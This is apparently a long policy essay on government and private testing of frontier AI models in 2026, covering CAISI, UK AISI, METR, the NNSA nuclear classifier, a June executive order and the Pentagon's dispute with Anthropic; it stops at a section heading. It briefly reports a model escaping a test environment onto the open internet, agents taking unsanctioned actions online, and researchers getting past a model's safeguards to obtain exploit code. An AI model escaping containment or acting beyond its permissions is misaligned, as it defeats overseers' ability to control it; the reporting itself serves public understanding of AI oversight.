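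To compare models over time, CAISI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Its method borrows from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, on one scale, where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In the simplest version, a model of ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400)). A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one 400 points stronger succeeds about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's score came from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than the other models'.

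CAISI also turns such scores into a lag in months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier. Officials can use a number like that more easily than a list of benchmark results. A tester who finds a fair way to calculate the lag may have more effect on chip policy than on the safety of any one model.

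The developer learns what the testers found and decides what to fix. Other agencies may also learn the results, since CAISI works with the defence, energy and intelligence departments. The public sees only what the centre publishes or what the developer includes in its system card, the document describing a new model's abilities and risks. Results from a separate classified cyber test, which Trump ordered in June 2026, are more restricted. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, notes that the director of the NSA decides when developers and outside researchers may learn them.

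Tests of this kind reveal more about what a model can do than about what it will do unasked. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), told the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, that older methods check only the final answer. If an agent has to book a flight, the test checks whether it booked the right one, and an evaluator who does not read every step can miss a serious mistake along the way. In July 2026, UK AISI found agents taking unsanctioned actions on the internet. In August, Kimi K3 got out of a test environment and onto the open internet while outside researchers were measuring its performance, according to a letter by Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. One of the researchers blamed the model's pursuit of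 a goal by any means and its lack of guardrails against cheating. New testers therefore have a lot to do, and no government has a standard way of doing it yet.

### The American centre from 2023 to 2025

The US AI Safety Institute began in November 2023, after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its job was to assess risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring companies and researchers together, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The Commerce Secretary named its leaders the following April, with Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, in charge of testing models for national security risks (Cooper, 2024, *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*). Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The other leaders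 came from Stanford, the University of Southern California, another Commerce agency and the White House science office. None of the leaders came straight from an intelligence agency, so a career in cleared roles was not how they got their jobs.

By the end of 2024 the institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It had also published the results of tests it ran with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. This was close to the job that people worried about AI risk had hoped for, in which a small group of specialists got early access to private models and told the public what they found.

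Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, and the administration dismissed recent hires at NIST as part of cuts across the federal government. Civil servants have job security when the president changes, but only after a probationary period in which their agency can dismiss them with little process. The institute was barely a year old, so many of its staff were still on probation.

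Wired reported that managers told the remaining staff to give priority to reducing "ideological bias" in the systems they evaluated and to work that would strengthen America's position in AI, according to Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took "safety" out of the centre's name and complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the centre's main role looked more or less the same. It would test models, write voluntary guidance and act as the industry's point of contact in government.

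The new remit turned the centre towards foreign models. Lutnick wanted it to look for hidden malicious behaviour in them and to track how widely people used them. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek, and its findings on security weaknesses were of practical use to American officials and businesses. The centre also kept testing American models, mostly in private. It was withholding most of its work well before anyone ordered it to. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the Miami Herald, and the public had seen only a handful.

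### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre. He was out after four days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a Commerce official who said the department had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still going through the hiring process. The two accounts are compatible, but only the Post's explains the sudden change.

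Burns's removal complicates the usual advice to build skills at a company and take them into government later. His time at Anthropic gave him the knowledge he needed for the job, but it also appears to be why he was removed. Applicants cannot predict which employers a future White House will distrust.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had no such problem. Fall had spent years at the Office of Naval Research and the Energy Department, where he directed the Office of Science in Trump's first term, and had then been a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. He resigned in July after three months, as the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). An official told reporters that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), but Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced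 him out. The administration gave no reason, so it is hard to tell which account is right. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been the centre's acting head since then.

In June, between the two departures, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order on AI testing. They also had it take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Wall Street Journal reported both instructions in an article that the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The executive order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency a separate, classified testing process. Some officials complained that this duplicated the work of the centre, which continued its own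 testing.

The halt was partial at first. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report published on 8 July, found the model's overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model released six months earlier. The joint report on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, and the centres updated it in August. Both reports concern Chinese models, and Khanna complained that the latest evaluations no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which Trump's AI Action Plan required the centre to study. By 8 November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether.

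Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked in June that the centre be free to publish where possible, since companies use its findings to avoid insecure Chinese models and outside researchers build on its methods. Khanna asked Lutnick in August to justify the removal of two directors and the block on reports. OpenAI also lobbied for the centre to have more money and a larger role. Companies rarely ask for a stronger inspector, but a civilian agency with experienced staff and no power to block a release is easy for them to accept, especially if the alternative is the NSA.

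In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its offices, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In April, the month of the two appointments, Lutnick had already invited both men to help manage the centre. In November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that centre staff had been told to report informally to a White House office.

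Critics fear that the White House will soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The move could help some staff and hurt others. The three officials who move may gain a say in decisions they could not have had at NIST. A tester who stays behind has an acting director, a second set of bosses in the White House and no public record of the work.

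The centre was also left out of several decisions that its staff might have expected to inform. The section on AI threats in the June national security memorandum named security officials but not the centre. Gold Eagle, a White House programme launched in July to coordinate reports of software flaws, also left it out, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. In June the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. This was its most forceful step against a private model that year, and it was Lutnick who lifted the ban. A testing job in the Commerce Department lets someone learn a lot about the models but gives them little control over decisions like that one.

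The American centre has had three names in three years, and its directors come and go, but its agreements with companies survived a change of president and its evaluations never stopped. Testers could have done technically good work on unreleased models throughout. They lost the means to warn the public, however, in a matter of weeks, on the word of officials who did not run the agency. Their career capital suffers too. Matheny's years at IARPA produced open research that later employers could read, while someone who joined the American centre in 2026 may leave with several years of work that nobody outside can judge.

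### Britain's better-funded version

The Associated Press says that the American centre gets $10 million a year, while 80,000 Hours has put its budget at about $15 million. The lower figure is the better one for the centre's own allocation, which is what the Associated Press describes. The higher one may include staff and money from elsewhere in NIST. UK AISI's budget is much larger than either figure. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies that UK AISI gets roughly $80 million a year, more than five times the higher American figure.

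Ten million dollars would pay about 60 people at the top salary for the testing job at Fort Belvoir, with nothing left for computers, benefits or office space. UK AISI advertises a technical staff of more than 100, so it can have separate teams for separate risks and build its own tests. A smaller centre has to choose which of this work to do.

British testing of Claude Mythos Preview is an example of what the money pays for. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, said that it excelled at finding security flaws in software, and at first limited it to selected companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, for defensive work. UK AISI tested it on The Last Ones, a 32-step test built before any model could complete it. Mythos Preview was the first to finish all the steps, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. By late July, four publicly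 released models had also finished the test, the best two in most of their attempts.

The result gave governments independent evidence that Anthropic's claims were more than marketing. It did not cause the restricted release, which Anthropic had already decided on. The clearer cases of developers responding to government testers involve specific weaknesses. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found. A developer that learns of a hole in its safeguards before release can close it, and finding such holes may be the most direct way for a government employee to make a private model safer.

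Transformer's comparison probably understates the American centre's ability. In September 2025 OpenAI credited CAISI with finding security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and said it had fixed them within a business day. CAISI's absence from the 2026 cards could mean its staff found less, or that they reported their findings through classified channels at a time when the White House wanted them quiet. Either way, the British testers got the public credit, which helps them recruit and show future employers what they did.

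UK AISI routinely publishes its test results, which describe two kinds of cyber test. One consists of narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, each testing a single skill. The other uses simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack. UK AISI has published results on both for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and announced that it would test Kimi K3 the same way once Moonshot released the model's parameters. Outsiders can therefore compare models over time and dispute the method.

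UK AISI also has more influence within its own government. Neither centre has regulatory powers, but Transformer describes UK AISI as feeding into regulation and working with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that protects the country's networks. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ has joined the institute. A British tester may therefore deal with intelligence officials without having had a career in intelligence.

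None of this required a British AGI project, or even leading British-owned developers. Britain has much less power over OpenAI and Anthropic than the US government does, yet both companies give its testers access. That suggests a testing centre can get a good deal of access through competence and steady funding. It also suggests the American centre's troubles in 2026 come from decisions in Washington rather than from anything inherent in government testing. An American who wants this kind of job has reason to follow the centre's politics as closely as its technical work. UK AISI's position could also change if a future British government cared less about it.

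### When companies let outsiders in

Private evaluators now do some of the same work. METR, an American non-profit best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI models can complete, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. Its staff needed the company's permission, but not a government job. In a stay that long, evaluators can study questions they couldn't answer by testing a finished model, such as how much the company's staff rely on AI agents and whether anyone would notice if one misbehaved.

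METR's findings can also reach politicians without passing through the White House. After the November elections, Wiblin cited a new METR report as part of the growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as early as 2027, and used that evidence to argue that Congress should act. The government's testers published nothing in those weeks. The non-profit offered a better platform in the autumn of 2026 for someone who wanted to inform the public.

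A private evaluator's access depends on the company's goodwill. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both promote independent evaluation, but the Associated Press notes that their companies can limit what evaluators see and can stop using them. Evaluators who expect to be invited back therefore have a reason to soften their criticism. The September accord creates the same problem on a larger scale, because the companies will choose and pay their own auditors.

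Government testers also need companies' consent, since the American agreements are voluntary. But refusing the Commerce Department is riskier for a company than refusing a non-profit, because the government buys AI, controls exports and showed in June that it could take a model off the market for weeks. Government testers can also use classified knowledge. To judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon or a new hacking method, a tester needs to know what works, and much of that is secret. METR cannot easily match this advantage, which is the strongest reason for a skilled evaluator to get a clearance.

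Logan Koepke, who works on civil rights and technology at the non-profit Upturn, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies run their own evaluations and hire outside auditors to check them. Government staff could usefully check the auditors' work by repeating a sample of their tests on the same models, with safeguards off, and comparing the results. The administration has not said how it will monitor the accord, and it has not given this job to the centre.

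Congress could secure CAISI's funding or legal status. Wiblin calls CAISI the likely home of American AI regulation and suggests funding it adequately through one of the bills that Congress has to pass each year, which are hard for a president to veto. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wants to make the centre a permanent part of NIST by law. If either plan succeeds, people who already know how to test frontier models for the government will be scarce and useful. But both plans could fail. Congress could also prefer an independent, industry-led body like the one that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July, modelled on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Testing jobs would then move out of government.

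Someone with strong technical skills therefore gives up little by starting outside government. In a few years at a non-profit evaluator, they learn the same methods and publish their work, and they can still move into government if the centre gets money and a clear mandate. METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that Christiano ran before the Commerce Department hired him to lead its testing.

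## Secret government testing of private models

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case where METR and other outside evaluators lack the secret knowledge a test requires. They cannot be sure which details in a chatbot's answer would help somebody build a weapon and which are in physics textbooks. A company could hire a former weapons designer, but the law would still forbid the designer to tell colleagues what they needed to know.

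### A filter for nuclear questions

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, attacking it as a hostile user might, to see whether it would reveal dangerous information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot later covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was to run until February 2025.

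Anthropic's engineers could do little with findings they weren't cleared to read. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave them a list of indicators that help distinguish conversations about developing a weapon from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic stresses in its 2025 account of the project that officials wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it. This let company staff learn what to look for without learning the secrets behind it. They used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email.

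The NNSA and Anthropic had difficulty checking the classifier together because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. So Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more than 300 artificial ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

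In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were the 5.2% of concerning prompts it missed, which made up 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 / 5.2) were concerning. A set of 300 would have had about 220 concerning prompts and only 80 harmless ones.

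A perfect score on 80 harmless prompts is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still get a perfect score about 45% of the time. A 1% error rate matters because nearly all real conversations are harmless. If users held a million conversations on nuclear subjects and 100 of them were attempts to get help with a weapon, the classifier would catch about 95. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

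The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. To deal with this, Anthropic had a second system summarise many flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to recognise them as harmless. The classifier also caught test messages from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic describes no other catches and gives no error rate for real traffic.

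Even so, this is the best-documented benefit of a cleared role in a world where companies own the models. Cleared specialists found out what a private model would reveal, and the company used their findings to build a safeguard. Anthropic says bridging the gap between a national security agency and a private company was harder than the technical work. Bridging that gap depended on someone at the NNSA deciding which warning signs were safe to write down for outsiders. Anthropic also said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA.

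### What the June order requires

Cyberattacks became the government's main concern in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks the same day. Officials then argued for weeks over how hard to press the companies. An early draft of an executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Trump postponed signing the order, and CBS News quotes him as saying he did not want to hinder the American lead over China.

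He signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, 60 days to create two things:

- A classified benchmark of how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials.
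- A voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order also says that nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. A company may decline to take part, and the order sets no penalty if it does.

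The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points lawmakers to several gaps in the order. The order doesn't define a covered frontier model and provides no new money. A major developer might not take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find a problem. Collecting sensitive details about models in federal computer systems would also create a target for spies.

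Another weakness is that the NSA helps set the standard against which its director then judges models. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outside expert can catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and work for the defence agencies, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The government has not adopted the proposal, but it would create cleared jobs that are attractive to people who want to test models without joining a spy agency.

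### Which agencies do the work

The order gives the NSA the most important job, but many other agencies also work on AI security. Horizon, the organisation behind the fellowships mentioned earlier, mapped their roles in June 2026 in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* The table draws on that map and covers both the order and the June national security memorandum.

| Body | Main tasks | Position in June 2026 |
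|---|---|---|
| NSA | Decides which models are covered; helps companies protect their models from theft | One of the government's deepest pools of cyber talent |
| Treasury | Co-leads the benchmark and framework; leads a clearinghouse for software flaws | New to AI policy, with little public information on which offices do the work |
| CISA | Co-leads the benchmark; orders civilian agencies to improve their defences | Had lost about a third of its staff in a year |
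| CAISSI, through NIST | Advises on the benchmark and framework; keeps its own agreements with developers | Small formal role and an uncertain future |
| Energy Department and its laboratories | Secure computing and a test range for national security AI | No task in the order, but a plausible home for more testing |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Reportedly led much of the order's drafting | A few dozen staff, some of whose AI specialists had recently left |
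| Director of National Intelligence | Leads collection and analysis on foreign AI | Focused on foreign models |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Export controls | No task in either document, but it helped restrict an American model |

Horizon notes that the Treasury had very little to do with AI policy six months earlier, and that few people would have predicted its new role. It adds that biology offices could become prominent if AI makes a similar leap in biology. Someone who chose an agency in 2024 to work on frontier AI would probably not have chosen the Treasury.

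A recruit can respond to this by acquiring skills that several agencies want and joining when the need is clear. Horizon says that people who understand both AI and a security field such as cyber are extremely scarce, and in June it called the next six months perhaps among the best times to join. Horizon had an interest in saying this because it was recruiting for its new AI Rapid Response Fellowship. But the fellowship moves experts into federal offices quickly, which is evidence that people can join after a crisis begins. Tech Force, a government programme that hires technologists for limited tours, is further evidence. Long clearance checks could still keep some late arrivals out of the most secret work.

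### Who switched off Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory approval, his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cyber work.

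Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive, which the company received on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it shut both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the directive, and describes it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

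The Commerce Department therefore caused the suspension, and Anthropic made it universal to comply. The evidence behind the directive came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards so that it would identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, but it's less clear which officials decided that it justified a ban. The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern.

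Anthropic thought the reaction was out of proportion. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the comparison. If the comparison is right, though, the ban kept people from a model that gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

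The company then trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also causes more refusals of harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISSI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

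Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. According to the German broadcaster DW, his letter lifting the restrictions, which Reuters saw, listed conditions Anthropic had accepted, including that it proactively detect and address security risks. Anthropic also announced that it would give the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, and provide computing power for government testing. These commitments go well beyond what the executive order calls for.

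The episode casts some doubt on the value of testing jobs. Government staff had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, along with UK AISI and private groups, but their work did not prevent the ban. A report from Amazon influenced the decision more than any public finding by a government tester. Testers were more useful afterwards, when the company and the Commerce Department needed someone to check the fix.

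### A framework the public cannot read

When officials finished the voluntary framework in early August, every developer had already seen what the government could do without one. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The order had classified the benchmark and its threshold but not the framework, so policymakers expected to read it. A White House official told Axios that the government would not necessarily broadcast the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified.

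On 4 August, White House staff went over the framework with the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that those who attended agreed to the arrangement. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) described the work as secret safety measures and reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's approach as ad hoc. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework.

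Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who briefed Axios on its contents. It covers closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, if they are state of the art and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and log everyone who used them. Officials from several offices would take part. At the August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to hand over versions close to public release rather than early ones.

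That last detail limits what testers can achieve. They can still report holes in a model's safeguards, but a problem caused by how the company trained the model could take far longer than 30 days to fix, and the company will have a release date in mind. Someone who wants to influence training would have more opportunity to do so inside the company.

The secrecy excludes many people. Developers with less advanced systems seem likely to fall outside the framework, and those who missed the meeting did not know what the framework said. Researchers cannot check the tests. Allied governments do not know whether they may become trusted partners. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), policymakers outside the process have to guess how the administration will carry out one of its main AI policies. Forlini (2026) notes that the companies that know the details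 can choose whether to take part.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A published cyber benchmark would tell attackers which skills the government fears most, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. These reasons hardly apply to rules about who keeps the logs or to the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a frontier model is commercially valuable, and secret criteria would make favouritism hard to detect.

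The NSA wants more access than the framework gives it. In late August, its deputy director said the agency wanted to see "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). A clearance is therefore worth more in 2026 than in 2024, when civilian testers at the Commerce Department were the main point of contact for frontier developers. Officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so it no longer offers the public a substitute.

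### How far state control will go

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks all this is an early stage of something much larger. His essay *Locked Down*, published the day after the August meeting, argues that states have always taken control of technologies that threaten their monopoly on force. Frontier models can now attack critical infrastructure, and similar abilities in biology may follow. Companies can offer only probabilistic reassurance, for example that a model's safeguards will have few workarounds or that stealing its abilities would take time. Leicht thinks no intelligence official will accept that for long.

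Leicht also thinks the state can get its way. AI depends on large data centres, fragile investment and the government's goodwill, so the companies will accept a good deal of control to stay competitive. The government also needs the companies for its strategic lead and the stock market. Leicht expects officials to start without new legal powers, by telling developers that they'd like a say, and he expects developers to agree. Once the state controls the chips and the best models, it could use those models to watch for rivals, which would make its control hard to undo.

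The Fable 5 suspension and Trump's choice of the Director of National Intelligence to lead the Super Intelligence Force both fit this account very well. But the formal rules have barely tightened. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, all of them voluntary according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Later that month, two members of Congress introduced a bill to protect AI models from foreign theft. It too would produce only voluntary standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Leicht worried about restrictions on open models, whose parameters anyone can download, but the framework leaves them out and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

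Voluntary rules don't refute Leicht, because he predicted that control would begin that way. This makes his forecast hard to test. If a leading developer refused to hand over a model and suffered no consequences, that would show that participation is voluntary in practice. If another developer lost access to its market after refusing, he would look right. Until then, the best reading is that participation is legally voluntary but risky to refuse, because the order limits only what officials may do under its own testing section, and the Commerce Department used export powers that it already had.

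The suspension also ended after 18 days, once the company made a repair and some promises. A government that wanted to take over the model could have kept the suspension in place. As Leicht describes, government control seems to have grown through short crises that each leave companies with a few more obligations. This is closer to the gradual path Cheng and Katzke expected than to a Manhattan Project.

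If Leicht is right, people with clearances will have more to do even if the government never builds AGI. But his remedy is to divide power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside groups. Someone persuaded by his essay has as much reason to work for a congressional committee or an independent assessor as for the NSA. Another capable person at the NSA might improve its decisions, but might also make it easier for the government to leave everyone else out.

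### What safety-minded staff have changed

The nuclear classifier is the clearest change that government staff helped make, but there is little reason to credit it to people who joined because of AI risk. Anthropic thanks the NNSA and the laboratories without naming anyone, and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was the NNSA's job long before chatbots. A weapons specialist with no interest in AGI could have done the same work. A recruit who cares mainly about AI might contribute little that another hire wouldn't, unless they brought technical skills the agency lacked.

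CAISSI's tests of the new Fable 5 safeguards may have helped persuade Lutnick to lift the controls, though only Anthropic's account connects the tests to the repair. It isn't obvious that the public became safer, because, by Anthropic's account, the original problem was minor and the new filter blocks more legitimate work.

The October practices come closer to what people worried about losing control of AI would want from government. They cover agents that, without being instructed to, undermine their operators' rules or human oversight. They recommend that developers watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained it before the agents resume work, and notify the government. CAISSI wrote them with CISA and the NSA's AI centre, by then renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center, and drew on its own experience of testing frontier models securely. The document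 is public and plainly about AI safety, but there is no evidence that a company has changed its conduct because of it.

There seems to be no public account of a company fixing or delaying a model because of the classified benchmark. That could mean the benchmark has achieved little, or that its successes are secret. The order limits the benchmark to cyber capabilities, so an insider worried about models evading human control would first have to persuade colleagues to measure that too. Even if they agreed, the NSA's director could decide to keep that testing secret.

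## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Government buyers can bargain over what a private AI model may do, unlike the testers who examine it before release. That bargaining power is the main reason 80,000 Hours gives for taking national security jobs. In early 2026 the Pentagon used its buying power to press Anthropic to remove safeguards, and the lawsuits that followed made the emails, memos and contract terms public.

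### Two limits on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon got its own versions, Claude Gov, in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a Pentagon security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic.

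Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than its public ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude Gov, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it.

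In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and on surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions without a person. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible things that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

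Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the talks and now helps run the Super Intelligence Force, thought the law should be the only limit. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, his objection is understandable, because a commander would not want to phone a supplier in the middle of an operation. Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

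On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand in a memorandum requiring every Pentagon contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use".

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the department's contractors. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits.

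Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to the military and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. He warned of civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

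The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies dropped Claude within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its filter for nuclear questions, told its teams to pause work that used the company's AI and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. It is unclear whether work on the filter was still under way. But the most productive known partnership between cleared specialists and a frontier developer depended on the government's relationship with Anthropic, which the specialists did not control.

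The formal designation, dated 3 March, cited two separate laws. The government's whole case for the designation was a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth's announcement. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to agreeing on a new contract. The department never carried out its threat to compel Anthropic.

### Two courts, two laws

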